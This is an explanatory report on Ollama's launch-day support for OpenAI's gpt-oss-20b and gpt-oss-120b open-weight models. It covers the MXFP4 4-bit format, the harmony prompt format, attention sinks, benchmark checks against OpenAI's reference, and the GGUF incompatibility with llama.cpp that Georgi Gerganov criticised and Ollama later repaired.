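# Ollama's partnership with OpenAI on the gpt-oss open-weight release

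## What OpenAI and Ollama launched on 5 August 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone may download and run on their own hardware. They were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer, supported both that day, and its developer, also called Ollama, announced a partnership with OpenAI.

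OpenAI calls the models open-weight. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model or train it further for a particular task. OpenAI did not release its training data or training code, which is why Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source". Others used the terms more loosely, and NVIDIA called the models open-source on launch day. The six-year gap in Engadget's title applies only to language models. During that time, OpenAI published Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text.

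### The software between the weights and the user

An inference engine is the software that loads a model's weights into memory and computes its output, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of this computation is arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. The engine passes each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, to a kernel, which is a small program written for particular hardware. If a new model uses a number format or an operation that the engine doesn't support, someone has to write new code before the model can run properly. When an engine supports such a model on release day, its developers have usually started work before then.

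Much of the software for running models at home goes back to Georgi Gerganov, the programmer who started the open-source library ggml. The library supplies the array arithmetic and the kernels for various processors. llama.cpp is a complete inference engine built on ggml, and both projects use the GGUF file format, which packs everything needed to run a model into a single file, as FAUN.dev explains. Ollama began as a wrapper around llama.cpp that let a user type a model's name and have the program fetch the weights, manage the memory and open a chat. By 2025 it was an alternative to llama.cpp for the same users, and its developers had written their own engine for newer models, though that engine still used ggml for its arithmetic, as AI Engineer's *Compression at the Edge* notes.

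Ollama's chief executive, Jeffrey Morgan, founded the company with Michael Chiang in 2021, and they released the first public version of Ollama in July 2023. According to BetaKit's *Kitematic founders nab $65 million USD to help devs run AI models*, they met at the University of Waterloo in Canada and had earlier built Kitematic, a graphical front end for Docker, the widely used system for packaging software so that it runs the same way on any machine. Docker bought Kitematic in 2015. Like Kitematic, Ollama puts a simple interface on technology that others find awkward to set up. The company is very small compared with OpenAI, and still had only 14 people in July 2026.

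### The two models

Both models are mixtures of experts, which means each layer contains many parallel sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert in the layer, selects the four with the highest scores and blends their outputs, giving more weight to the higher scores. The whole model must be in memory, but only a fraction of it is used to compute each token. The figures below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

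| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 20.9 billion | 116.8 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Layers | 24 | 36 |
| Experts per layer | 32 | 128 |
| Experts used per token | 4 | 4 |
| Size of the published weights | 12.8 GiB | 60.8 GiB |
| Memory needed, according to OpenAI | 16 GB | one 80 GB GPU |

The weights take up so little room because OpenAI quantized them, storing each number in fewer bits with some loss of precision. It put the experts' weights, more than 90% of the total, into a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) reports that the smaller model runs on a 16 GB graphics card in MXFP4 but needs about 48 GB in a 16-bit format. Only the smaller model was realistic for most home computers, because the larger one needs an 80 GB GPU, which is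 data-centre equipment.

Both models handle text only. OpenAI released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. OpenAI also asked users, in a short usage policy, to obey the law.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) put gpt-oss-120b at near-parity with o4-mini on core reasoning tests and gpt-oss-20b at a level similar to o3-mini. The comparison is OpenAI's own, with two of the smaller reasoning models it then offered as paid services. Its model card of the same day makes slightly weaker claims, that the larger model "approaches" o4-mini and the smaller one lags on tests that depend on knowledge. On one of these tests, a set of PhD-level science questions, the developer Simon Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good* that o4-mini scored 81.4% and gpt-oss-120b 80.1%, while o3-mini scored 77% and gpt-oss-20b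 71.5%. The first independent ranking Willison cited, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, made gpt-oss-120b the strongest American open-weight model, behind the much larger Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B.

### What Ollama delivered

Users got the models by updating to version 0.11.0 of Ollama and typing one of two commands:

```
ollama run gpt-oss:20b
ollama run gpt-oss:120b
```

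Those who preferred to avoid the command line could pick the model from a menu in Ollama's new desktop app. Willison's download of the smaller model came to 14 GB, and it occupied about 13.3 GB of memory on a Mac while answering a prompt, so OpenAI's figure of 16 GB held up, at least for short exchanges. (On the same day Ollama also opened Turbo, a paid service that ran the two models on its own servers.)

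Ollama's launch announcement, *OpenAI gpt-oss* (2025), lists function calling, web browsing, Python tool calls, structured outputs, access to the model's full reasoning, adjustable reasoning effort and fine-tuning as features. Most of these belonged to the models and came with them to every platform. For example, OpenAI trained the models to recognise three levels of reasoning effort, low, medium and high, which are set by a line in the system prompt. At higher levels, the model reasons for longer before it answers. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b without tools scored 37.1% at low effort and 91.7% at high. When Willison asked the same model for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, it reasoned for 0.07 seconds at low effort and nearly six minutes at high. Willison was using LM Studio, a competing desktop program, which offered the same three levels in a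 menu on launch day.

Web search was more Ollama's own work. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to write requests to search the web or open a page, but a language model cannot reach the internet itself, so another program has to carry out the requests and return the results. Ollama built such a search function into its product, which users had to switch on.

Ollama presented access to the models' full reasoning as an aid to debugging and trust. But OpenAI had deliberately not trained the models to keep their reasoning presentable, and it advised developers not to show it directly to their applications' users.

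Ollama also wrote new kernels for MXFP4 and had to reproduce harmony, the prompt format on which OpenAI had trained the models. Ollama's release notes for version 0.11.0, *OpenAI gpt-oss*, repeated its announcement almost word for word, including the statement that it had worked with OpenAI to benchmark its implementation against OpenAI's own.

The announcement named a second partner, the chipmaker NVIDIA. Ollama was working with NVIDIA to speed up gpt-oss on GeForce RTX and RTX PRO graphics cards, which NVIDIA sells for gaming PCs and workstations. On its RTX blog, NVIDIA called the Ollama app the easiest way to try the models on a PC with one of these cards. It recommended a card with at least 24 GB of memory for Ollama and 16 GB for the other programs it covered, but did not explain the difference. Longer conversations do need more memory. When Willison raised LM Studio's context limit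 to the maximum, memory use rose from 11.7 to 17.4 GB.

NVIDIA also worked on software other than Ollama. The same post describes its contributions to llama.cpp and ggml, and covers Microsoft's Foundry Local. The post gives a speed of up to 256 tokens per second on the GeForce RTX 5090 but doesn't attribute it to a particular program. llama.cpp's *readme : update hot topics*, which announced gpt-oss support, linked to the post as "Collaboration with NVIDIA". In a separate newsroom item, NVIDIA wrote that it and OpenAI had worked on optimizations for FlashInfer, Hugging Face, llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM.

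### What "partnership" meant

Ollama said it "partners with OpenAI" to bring the models to its platform. The only joint activity it described was the benchmarking. OpenAI publishes reference implementations, its own code for running gpt-oss, and developers of other engines can find mistakes by comparing their output with that code's. The comparison is useful because an engine with a subtle error in the arithmetic or the prompt format will often still produce fluent text, only of lower quality. Ollama said it aimed to match the quality of OpenAI's code, but gave no figures in the announcement.

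OpenAI used the same word for a much wider group. It wrote that it had "partnered ahead of launch" with deployment platforms and gave fourteen names:

- Azure, AWS, Databricks, Vercel and Cloudflare, which sell cloud services;
- Fireworks, Together AI, Baseten and OpenRouter, which give developers paid access to hosted models;
- vLLM, Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio, which are programs for running models on hardware one controls;
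- Hugging Face, the site from which people download the weights.

The grouping is this report's own. OpenAI gave the names in a single list, with Ollama fourth, and did not distinguish it from the other thirteen. The list began with "such as", so it may not be complete. OpenAI separately listed four hardware makers (NVIDIA, AMD, Cerebras and Groq) and three organisations that had tried the models in practice (AI Sweden, Orange and Snowflake).

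In an August 2025 Hacker News discussion, which the reader site frontpage reproduces, a user called hodgehog11 made a stronger claim, writing that Ollama's team "were the only ones at the table with OpenAI" many months before the release. Another user, anoncareer0212, replied that this was untrue and that llama.cpp had also had early access. When pressed, hodgehog11 said the claim came from a conversation of about ten minutes with Ollama's representatives at their booth at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. The representatives had not been free to name OpenAI, and hodgehog11 had worked out the name from the timing. hodgehog11 then accepted that llama.cpp had had early access, but still maintained that Ollama had been in talks with OpenAI sooner, as the first point of contact.

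The original claim is inconsistent with OpenAI's list and with what was ready on the day. Hugging Face reported that llama.cpp supported MXFP4 natively from the first day and that vLLM's developers had already optimized kernels for the models. Willison ran gpt-oss-20b in LM Studio before trying Ollama. The llama.cpp code was merged into the main project within an hour of Willison writing about it. It comprised 48 commits touching 83 files, which is probably too much to have been written from scratch in an afternoon. Ollama may have had a small lead in convenience, because Willison expected the ready-made llama.cpp package for Macs to take another day or two.

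The weaker claim, that Ollama talked to OpenAI first, could be true. Neither company has said when their work began, and anoncareer0212 offered no more documentation than hodgehog11 did. It is reasonably clear that Ollama had started before the release. Gerganov, who disapproved of Ollama's approach, wrote that its developers had altered their own copy of ggml in advance, which let them announce support on the first day. His comment is quoted in *ollama load error*, a Hugging Face discussion opened by kwangtek.

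There is no documented contract, payment or exclusive arrangement between OpenAI and Ollama, and neither company mentions one in its launch material. One participant in the Hacker News thread suggested, without offering evidence, that Ollama was courting corporate partners or taking their money. Exclusivity would have meant little after 5 August, because the Apache licence allowed anyone, including Ollama, to distribute the models without an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI could still give Ollama a chance to prepare before the weights were public, and it gave the same chance to at least some of the other platforms.

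## How MXFP4 works and what Ollama built to run it

Ollama had to do much of its preparation for the launch because OpenAI chose to publish the experts' weights in MXFP4. The format was already a public standard, but inference engine developers had previously had little reason to support it.

### Where the format came from

MXFP4 comes from the Microscaling Formats (MX) Alliance, not from OpenAI or Ollama. AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm formed the alliance in 2023 to standardise compact number formats for AI, according to Microsoft's *Fostering AI infrastructure advancements through standardization*. The alliance's first specification defined four formats, MXFP8, MXFP6, MXFP4 and MXINT8, according to TechPowerUp. The final digit is the number of bits per value. The companies released the specification through the Open Compute Project, an industry body for open hardware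 standards, and TweakTown reported that anyone could use it without a licence. *MXCode* (2026) shows that a revised version, released in October 2026, kept the same encoding for MXFP4.

In *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023), Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues from six of the seven companies tested how the formats affect accuracy by rounding the numbers in trained models, without further training. With the weights of OpenAI's GPT-3 in MXFP4 and its activations (the intermediate results of the computation) in MXFP8, its score on easy science questions did not change, but its score on questions about international law fell from 50% to 33%. The accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 77.4% to 42.4% with both weights and activations in MXFP4. A short period of further training with the rounding switched on brought it back to 74.9%.

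A model can therefore adapt to the format if its training includes the rounding. OpenAI quantized the experts' weights during post-training, the stage in which it taught the models to reason and use tools. It also ran its evaluations with the weights in MXFP4, according to release notes quoted in *Ollama GPT-OSS Structured Output Issues*, a developer's account from October 2025. People who download the 4-bit weights thus get the model OpenAI tested rather than a degraded copy. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) describes gpt-oss as the first large language model, to its authors' knowledge, with native support for a 4-bit floating-point format.

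In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at AMD (2026) trained a model with the architecture of gpt-oss-20b from scratch in simulated MXFP4. Its validation loss, a measure of prediction error, was 3.335, compared with 3.328 for the same training in 16 bits.

### How 32 weights share a scale

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. MXFP4 uses one bit for the sign, two for an exponent and one for a fraction, which gives the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The largest is only 12 times the smallest non-zero one, as *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) points out, and the weights of a large model vary far more than that. The format therefore divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale for each block. The scale takes 8 bits and is always a power of two. To recover a weight, an engine multiplies its 4-bit value by the block's scale. The storage cost per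 weight is:

```
(32 × 4 + 8) / 32 = 4.25 bits
```

*Cruella* (2026) sets out the usual rule for choosing the scale. The encoder takes the largest magnitude in the block, rounds it down to a power of two, and divides by 4, which is the largest power of two among the 4-bit values. If the largest weight is 0.09, the power of two below it is 1/16 and the scale is 1/64. The encoder then divides every weight in the block by 1/64 and rounds to the nearest available value. For four of the 32 weights, this could look as follows:

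| Original weight | Divided by 1/64 | Nearest 4-bit value | Weight after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 5.76 | 6 | 0.09375 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.046875 |
| −0.02 | −1.28 | −1.5 | −0.0234375 |
| 0.003 | 0.192 | 0 | 0 |

The two larger weights are off by 4% and 6%, −0.02 is off by 17%, and the smallest weight becomes zero. A single outlier makes these errors much worse. If the same block also contained a weight of 0.9, the scale would rise to 1/8. Then 0.09 and 0.05 would both decode to 0.0625, −0.02 would become zero, and 0.9 would be too large for the 4-bit range and decode to 0.75.

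NVIDIA's competing format, NVFP4, reduces the problem by using blocks of 16 values and scales that need not be powers of two. Ollama added NVFP4 to its engine for Apple computers in June 2026 and said that it gives better output than other 4-bit formats (Ollama, 2026).

### The memory sum

The published size of gpt-oss-20b follows almost exactly from these numbers. OpenAI's model card lists 19.12 billion parameters in the blocks that contain the experts. About 1.8 billion more are in the attention layers and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, and OpenAI left these at 16 bits.

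```
19.12 billion × 4.25 bits = 10.16 GB
 1.80 billion × 16 bits   =  3.60 GB
Total                     = 13.76 GB, or 12.8 GiB
```

A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB. The model card also lists 12.8 GiB. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up about 42 GB, three times as much. Hugging Face gave a figure of 48 GB for running it in 16 bits, presumably because an engine also needs working memory. For gpt-oss-120b, the same calculation gives 60.7 GiB, close to the published 60.8 GiB. A 16-bit version would need about 234 GB, or at least three 80 GB GPUs.

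### Ollama's kernels

An engine gets this saving only if it can compute with the weights in MXFP4. An engine without MXFP4 kernels can unpack the weights to 16 bits, as Hugging Face's Transformers library did on machines that lacked the right software or GPU, or convert them to another 4-bit format it supports. Converting keeps the model small but rounds the weights a second time, to values that OpenAI didn't use in training.

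Ollama avoided both. It said its engine supported MXFP4 "natively without additional quantizations or conversions", using new kernels written for the purpose. Its announcement did not describe how those kernels work, but the vLLM project, whose engine is used mainly on servers, explained how its own do. Each byte of memory holds two 4-bit values, which the kernel unpacks during the matrix multiplication. For each block, it needs 16 bytes of weights and one byte of scale. It looks up the value of each 4-bit code, multiplies it by the matching input and adds up the 32 products. Because all 32 weights share a scale, the kernel can apply the scale once, to the sum. The full-size weights never all have to be in memory at once.

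Some recent chips, including NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090, can multiply MXFP4 values directly. Apple's chips, older NVIDIA cards and ordinary processors have to convert the values to a wider format first, so on them MXFP4 saves memory but not arithmetic. People run Ollama on all of these, so it needed kernels for several kinds of hardware. Ollama put the kernels into its own modified copy of ggml, a choice Gerganov criticised.

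vLLM got more direct help. For NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, it used a kernel that OpenAI's own engineers had written in Triton, a language for GPU programming, and for the newer Blackwell GPUs it used one from NVIDIA. Its launch post thanked seven OpenAI employees by name. Those kernels were for data-centre GPUs and would have been little use on a MacBook, so Ollama could not simply have adopted them. But the comparison does suggest that OpenAI's closest documented engineering work on an outside engine was with vLLM.

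### Attention sinks

Besides loading the weights correctly, software that runs gpt-oss must handle its attention layers, which differ from the usual design. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this in parallel. A head gives every token a score, then applies softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An ordinary head must therefore attend to something, even if nothing in the text is relevant.

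OpenAI gave every head an additional learned number, the attention sink, which enters the denominator of the softmax:

```
weight of token j = exp(score_j) / (exp(sink) + sum over all tokens k of exp(score_k))
```

If an attention head scores two tokens 0 each, both get a weight of 50% without a sink. A sink with a score of 3 cuts each weight to about 4.5%. The remaining 91% goes to the sink, which adds nothing to the output, so the head has almost no effect on the token being processed.

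Each of the 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b has 64 heads, so the model has 1,536 of these numbers. They take up almost no memory, but an attention kernel written for other models does not support them. Jay Shah of Colfax International adapted an existing kernel, FlashAttention 3, for vLLM. Ollama did not mention sinks in its announcement, but it had to implement them to run the models correctly. It also had to handle layers that alternate between attending to the whole text and attending to only the last 128 tokens, and an activation function that OpenAI calls unconventional.

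### Harmony

Every chat model takes its input in a certain layout, with markers showing who wrote what. The layout for gpt-oss, called harmony, is more elaborate than most. Its five roles, in descending order of authority, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The system message contains fixed items such as the date and the reasoning effort. The application's own instructions, which go in the system prompt for other models, belong in the developer message.

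The model also divides its output into channels. Reasoning goes into the "analysis" channel, calls to an application's functions into "commentary", and the answer into "final". An engine has to read the markers as the text arrives and send each part to the right place. If it gets this wrong, users may see raw reasoning in place of an answer, or a program may wait for a tool call that ended up in the chat text.

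The engine also has to decide which earlier reasoning to send back to the model on the next turn. OpenAI removed all earlier reasoning from the conversations it trained the models on, so the engine should normally remove it too. But when the model calls a tool partway through its reasoning, the engine has to send that reasoning back along with the tool's result. In its model card, OpenAI says that using the format correctly is critical to getting the best performance from the models.

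OpenAI's own files also contained mistakes. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user reported that the prompt template published with gpt-oss-120b departed from the harmony specification. Fireworks AI, one of the launch partners, fixed a fault in the harmony tokenizer and then measured better tool use than OpenAI had reported. It estimated that OpenAI's scores were 5 to 10% too low, but said a different test setup might account for some of the difference.

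### Checking an engine against the reference

OpenAI's *gpt-oss* code repository includes reference implementations of the models. One is a plain version for teaching, so inefficient that it needs at least four H100 GPUs. Another uses Triton and is faster. OpenAI's guide for developers of other engines, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, warns that getting the models to perform as expected may take some time.

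Comparing the text both programs produce from the same prompts is a poor check, because small differences in rounding can change a token and everything after it, even when both programs are correct. OpenAI instead supplied a compatibility test, which checks whether an engine handles things like tool calls properly, and a set of benchmarks, which show whether the model scores about as well as it should. In *gpt-oss*, Willison (2025) describes running one of the benchmarks, the AIME mathematics test, on gpt-oss-20b in LM Studio. The test runs each of its 30 questions eight times, which at low effort took a MacBook Pro about three and a half hours.

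vLLM published its results from these benchmarks. They are shown here beside the scores in OpenAI's model card, all in per cent and without tools. GPQA is the set of PhD-level science questions.

| Model and effort | GPQA, OpenAI | GPQA, vLLM | AIME 2025, OpenAI | AIME 2025, vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 56.8 | 56.8 | 37.1 | 38.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 66.0 | 67.5 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
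| gpt-oss-20b, high | 71.5 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 85.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 67.1 | 65.3 | 50.4 | 51.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 73.1 | 72.4 | 80.0 | 79.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 80.1 | 79.4 | 92.5 | 93.0 |

In eleven of the twelve pairs, the two scores are within three points of each other. The exception is gpt-oss-20b on AIME at high effort, where vLLM's score is almost six points lower. With 240 answers and a score near 90%, chance would typically move a result by about two points, so the gap is larger than expected but doesn't prove a fault.

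Some hosts did much worse. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b at high effort on AIME 2025 through companies that offered the model online. Willison reports median scores from 93.3%, which six hosts reached, down to 36.7% for CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models and so may not have been running the same weights. The results for Groq (86.7%), Amazon (83.3%) and Microsoft's Azure (80%) are more telling because OpenAI had named all three as launch partners.

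Azure's engineers found that they were using an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. OpenAI's score for medium effort is also 80%. By 20 August both Azure and Groq had risen to 93.3%, while Amazon was at 80%. Early access did not guarantee a correct implementation, and only an outside test revealed the errors.

Ollama wasn't among the hosts in that comparison, and it released no scores at launch to support its claim to match the reference. It promised an in-depth engineering post, but it is unclear whether one appeared. The claim may well be true, but outsiders can't check it from what Ollama released at the time.

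Later tests of Ollama with models other than gpt-oss give some reason for caution. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B scored ten percentage points below the reference on school mathematics problems when run in Ollama. In *SiliconBench* (2026), the small model Qwen3-0.6B did as well in Ollama as in the reference on a text-classification test without examples. With five examples in the prompt, it scored 0.45 in Ollama, against 0.74 in both the reference and llama.cpp.

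Benchmarks are also slow and rather imprecise. *DiFR* (2025) presents a more precise method that compares a host's output with a trusted copy of the model, token by token. In a trial on five hosts of a Llama model, an outdated prompt template likely caused much of the divergence at two of them, and the same kind of mistake is easy to make with harmony.

### Faults in tool calls and structured output

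Ollama's users soon found errors, and most of those on record were in its handling of harmony rather than in the arithmetic. Version 0.11.5, released later in August 2025, fixed several of them, according to the release notes copied in NewReleases' *github rjmalagon/ollama-linux-amd-apu v0.11.5*. Before the fixes, Ollama returned an error when the model wrote a badly formed tool call. Its OpenAI-compatible interface, which lets programs written for OpenAI's paid service use a local model, did not accept a message containing both text and a tool call. It also dropped the tool's name when passing a result back to the model.

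The same interface had not supported the reasoning-effort setting, so a program's request for high effort through it would have had no effect. A similar fault lowered Azure's score by 13 points. The problem did not affect people who set the effort in Ollama itself, so a benchmark run that way would not have revealed it.

Structured output took longer to repair. This feature lets a program specify the exact form of the answer, usually with a schema for JSON, a common data format, so that it can process the result automatically. In October 2025, *Ollama GPT-OSS Structured Output Issues* still reported that gpt-oss:20b often returned incomplete JSON or surrounded it with commentary, and sometimes wrote a correct answer and then continued with unrelated text. The feature worked well in Ollama with another model, Qwen3, which suggests that gpt-oss and its format caused the problem. It probably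 arises because the schema should apply only to the final channel, but the model first writes free text in the analysis channel.

vLLM had similar problems, so Ollama was not unusually careless here. By October, successive fixes had made Ollama's handling of harmony more reliable, but structured output with gpt-oss still did not match what users were accustomed to from earlier models. The developer's advice was to put the schema in the prompt as well, check every answer, and use a different model where the format really mattered.

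## The incompatibility with llama.cpp and its repair

On release day, Ollama could run the copies of gpt-oss it distributed itself, but it couldn't load GGUF files of the model made for llama.cpp. The problem lasted until later in August 2025 and drew public criticism from Gerganov, whose library Ollama had modified.

### Two versions of the same code

Ollama keeps its own copy of llama.cpp and ggml and updates it periodically. In a note stored with that copy, Ollama (2025) says that its developers generally try to send their changes upstream "to avoid drift" and that they carry only a small set of patches. Under their written procedure, they also propose new features to llama.cpp and drop their own patches once upstream accepts them.

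For gpt-oss, however, Ollama merged its support at 12:21 p.m. Pacific time on launch day, according to its *Commit graph*, a log of changes to its code. The support came in pull request 11672, a proposed code change that added a data type for MXFP4 weights to Ollama's copy of ggml, with matrix multiplication for ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. It also included the harmony parser and the reasoning levels. The log dates only the merge, but four developers contributed and had already fixed a crash on older versions of macOS, so they had almost certainly started well before that day.

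llama.cpp merged its own support on the same day. Its commit message, preserved in a copy of the project's *quantize* directory, lists a separate MXFP4 type, a separate implementation of attention sinks, and new ggml operations for other unusual parts of the model, such as its activation function. This code also ran through Vulkan, a system for programming GPUs from various makers, whereas Ollama had concentrated on NVIDIA and Apple. From 5 August there were two versions of ggml that could run gpt-oss, and neither project had built on the other's.

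### Why the files did not load

Ollama can fetch GGUF files directly from Hugging Face. In the discussion that kwangtek opened there, a user tried this with an 11 GB version of gpt-oss-20b from Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized versions of popular models. Ollama downloaded and verified the file, then stopped with the error "unable to load model". Unsloth replied that Ollama did not yet support any GGUF files for gpt-oss, and pointed users to llama.cpp or LM Studio. Another user got the same error with a fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b that they had converted to GGUF with Unsloth's tools, although Ollama had advertised fine-tuning as a feature of the models.

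In indigodaddy's *Ollama and gguf*, the Hacker News discussion of the problem, the user magicalhippo reported the reverse failure, in which llama.cpp could not load the copy of gpt-oss-20b that Ollama had downloaded. Anyone who only ran the model in Ollama with `ollama run gpt-oss:20b` would not have noticed the incompatibility, because Ollama supplied files that matched its own code.

Both kinds of file used the GGUF format, but GGUF is only a container, so a program that opens one must also recognise the data type of each array of weights and interpret its byte layout correctly. The two kinds of file differed in how they arranged MXFP4 weights, which are stored two to a byte. The first byte of a block can hold weights 1 and 2, or weights 1 and 17. The block has the same size and contains the same numbers in both layouts, but a program that reads one layout as the other will put most of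 the weights in the wrong places.

The project's log confirms that Ollama had used its own layout for MXFP4 weights. On 26 August 2025, Ollama developer Michael Yang changed the program that converts OpenAI's files so that it wrote the weights in "ggml layout". Until then, Ollama had to rearrange the weights each time it loaded the model.

The model's architecture label also differed. SimonPu's *gpt-oss:20b_Q4_K_M*, a version for Ollama, is labelled "gptoss", while files for llama.cpp, such as *Gpt-OSS-20B-MXFP4-GGUF*, use "gpt-oss". An engine uses this label to choose the code that runs the model, so a missing hyphen can stop a file from loading.

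Ollama and llama.cpp both kept OpenAI's MXFP4 values without rounding them again, so the weights did not cause the incompatibility. The person who published *Gpt-OSS-20B-MXFP4-GGUF* had first expanded the experts' weights to 32 bits and quantized them again, but found that this made the model worse. The two projects' separate attention code affected speed but did not cause the loading errors, because a GGUF file stores weights and settings, while the code for each operation is in the engine.

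### Gerganov's criticism and Ollama's reply

Users reported the loading failure to Ollama as issue 11714. Gerganov replied there, complaining that none of Ollama's maintainers seemed to care enough to explain the cause. In the comment, which kwangtek's discussion reproduces, he wrote that Ollama's developers had forked ggml before the release and "did not coordinate the changes with the upstream maintainers". As a result, Ollama could not read most of the gpt-oss files in circulation, and its implementation was "significantly slower and unoptimized".

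Gerganov also accused Ollama of putting publicity first. The fork had let Ollama announce support on the first day and appear in the major launch announcements. Now that the marketing was over, he wrote, Ollama would throw out the fork and copy the upstream code. Meanwhile, users would waste days trying to learn why their files didn't work, without help and sometimes with wrong information.

In a separate exchange, quoted in the Hacker News discussion, Gerganov said he expected poor performance because Ollama's MXFP4 kernels had "too much branching" and its implementation of attention sinks was "really inefficient". Branching slows a GPU because threads run in groups that carry out the same instruction together. If threads in a group take different branches, the GPU runs the branches one after another, leaving some threads idle each time. Gerganov was judging from the code and did not give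 a measurement.

Ollama replied that it had worked to implement MXFP4 correctly and had validated its results against OpenAI's reference implementation. It promised to share more later and pointed to a speed test by a member of the public, ivanfioravanti, which it said it had neither run nor paid for. This was at best a partial answer, because code can produce correct output slowly, and matching OpenAI's output did not help people whose files would not load.

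Gerganov did not believe the speed test because its chart showed Ollama generating text faster as the context grew, and finishing a 16,000-token run in less time than an 8,000-token one. Generation should slow down as the context grows, because the model has more earlier text to process for each new token. Gerganov asked whether Ollama was limiting the context to 8,000 tokens. This is plausible because Ollama's launch code set a minimum context of 8,192 tokens for gpt-oss and raised any lower setting to that figure. If the tester had left the context at the minimum, Ollama would have had to cut the longer prompts, and the chart would have compared runs of similar length. But users could choose a higher limit, and the quoted exchange ends without an answer.

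There is no published comparison of Ollama and llama.cpp at launch with known hardware, versions and settings. *guide : running gpt-oss with llama.cpp* has some well-documented results for llama.cpp alone. For example, one user reported about 94 tokens per second for gpt-oss-20b on an AMD RX 7900 XT graphics card with 20 GB of memory, using llama.cpp build 6194, ROCm 6.4.1 and the model's full context length. The speed fell slowly as the context filled. Without an Ollama run on the same machine, this result can't be used to compare the two programs.

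Ollama was probably slower, though how much slower is unknown. It soon replaced its own code with upstream's, and its next release notes listed better performance for gpt-oss. But "unoptimized" slightly overstates this, because the launch code already included an optimisation for NVIDIA GPUs that read eight weights from memory at a time.

### Whether Ollama could have avoided the fork

The main argument for Ollama's approach comes second-hand from hodgehog11, the Hacker News user who had spoken to Ollama's representatives at a conference. According to hodgehog11, the representatives said that llama.cpp adopts new research quickly, so its speed keeps changing and things often break. When Ollama updated its copy to support a new model, an older model would sometimes stop working, and a partner would complain. By writing its own engine, Ollama could promise partners that a model would work on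 release day, even if it ran more slowly.

Other participants were not convinced. One suggested staying on an older, tested build of llama.cpp, as Linux distributions do with the Linux kernel. Another proposed shipping several versions side by side, since llama.cpp's two main files totaled less than 8 MB, while Ollama's Windows download was about 700 MB. A third user replied that maintaining several engines would be painful whatever their size. hodgehog11 could not name a specific breakage, but a person who had worked on llama.cpp accepted that things do break and blamed the pace of new models and the faulty files that often come with them.

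Even if the account is accurate, it explains why Ollama wanted its own engine but not why it needed its own version of MXFP4. The engine relied on ggml anyway. Ollama could have kept the engine and used the same data type and byte layout as upstream, which would have made the GGUF files much easier to support.

Secrecy better explains the incompatibility. Ollama could not follow its usual procedure before the launch, because a public pull request to llama.cpp would have revealed OpenAI's plans. It also could not copy llama.cpp's gpt-oss code, which became public only on launch day. To stay compatible, the two projects would have had to work together in private.

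There are signs that this was possible. llama.cpp's commit message refers to component changes numbered 1, 6, 7, 11 and 13, while the main project's numbering had passed 15,000 by that month, so its developers probably built the support in a separate, private repository. The message also mentions compatibility with a "new checkpoint", which suggests that they had received more than one version of the weights. One of the contributors, Xuan Son Nguyen, signed with a Hugging Face address, and OpenAI listed both Hugging Face and llama.cpp as partners, so people connected with two of the partners had cooperated before the release.

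If hodgehog11's account is right, Ollama also knew before the launch that llama.cpp had early access, and could at least have asked OpenAI for permission to exchange information with llama.cpp's developers. It is not known whether Ollama asked or whether OpenAI would have agreed. llama.cpp's developers could have made the same request if they knew about Ollama's work.

Ollama could also have waited for llama.cpp's code and adopted it after the launch. That later took nine days, so Ollama would probably have missed the first day and its publicity. One participant in the Hacker News discussion thought the uproar was unwarranted, because Ollama had forked the code to be ready on time and now had to reconcile it with llama.cpp's, and because new models often have compatibility problems for much longer. That is a fair point about the length of the delay, but it doesn't excuse leaving users to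 work out the cause for themselves.

### The repair

Ollama merged the upstream code on 14 August 2025, in pull request 11823, much as Gerganov had predicted. Version 0.11.5 followed later that month, and a user in kwangtek's Hugging Face discussion confirmed that Unsloth's files now loaded. The release notes copied by NewReleases also list better scheduling across several GPUs and lower memory use on machines with more than two. Another user in the discussion later reported having just moved a whole collection of GGUF files from Ollama to llama-swap, a program that switches between models running in llama.cpp.

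Ollama still had to support the gpt-oss files it had distributed in its original layout, so it rearranged their weights during loading. This presumably spared users a second download of about 14 GB. The change of 26 August removed this step for newly converted files. It may account for some of the faster loading in version 0.11.8, whose notes appear in NewReleases' *github rjmalagon/ollama-linux-amd-apu v0.11.8*. That version also turned on flash attention by default for gpt-oss on systems that support it. Flash attention computes the attention weights in small pieces, so the GPU does not have to write a large table of scores to memory and read it back. The notes give no speeds for either release.

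### The return to llama.cpp

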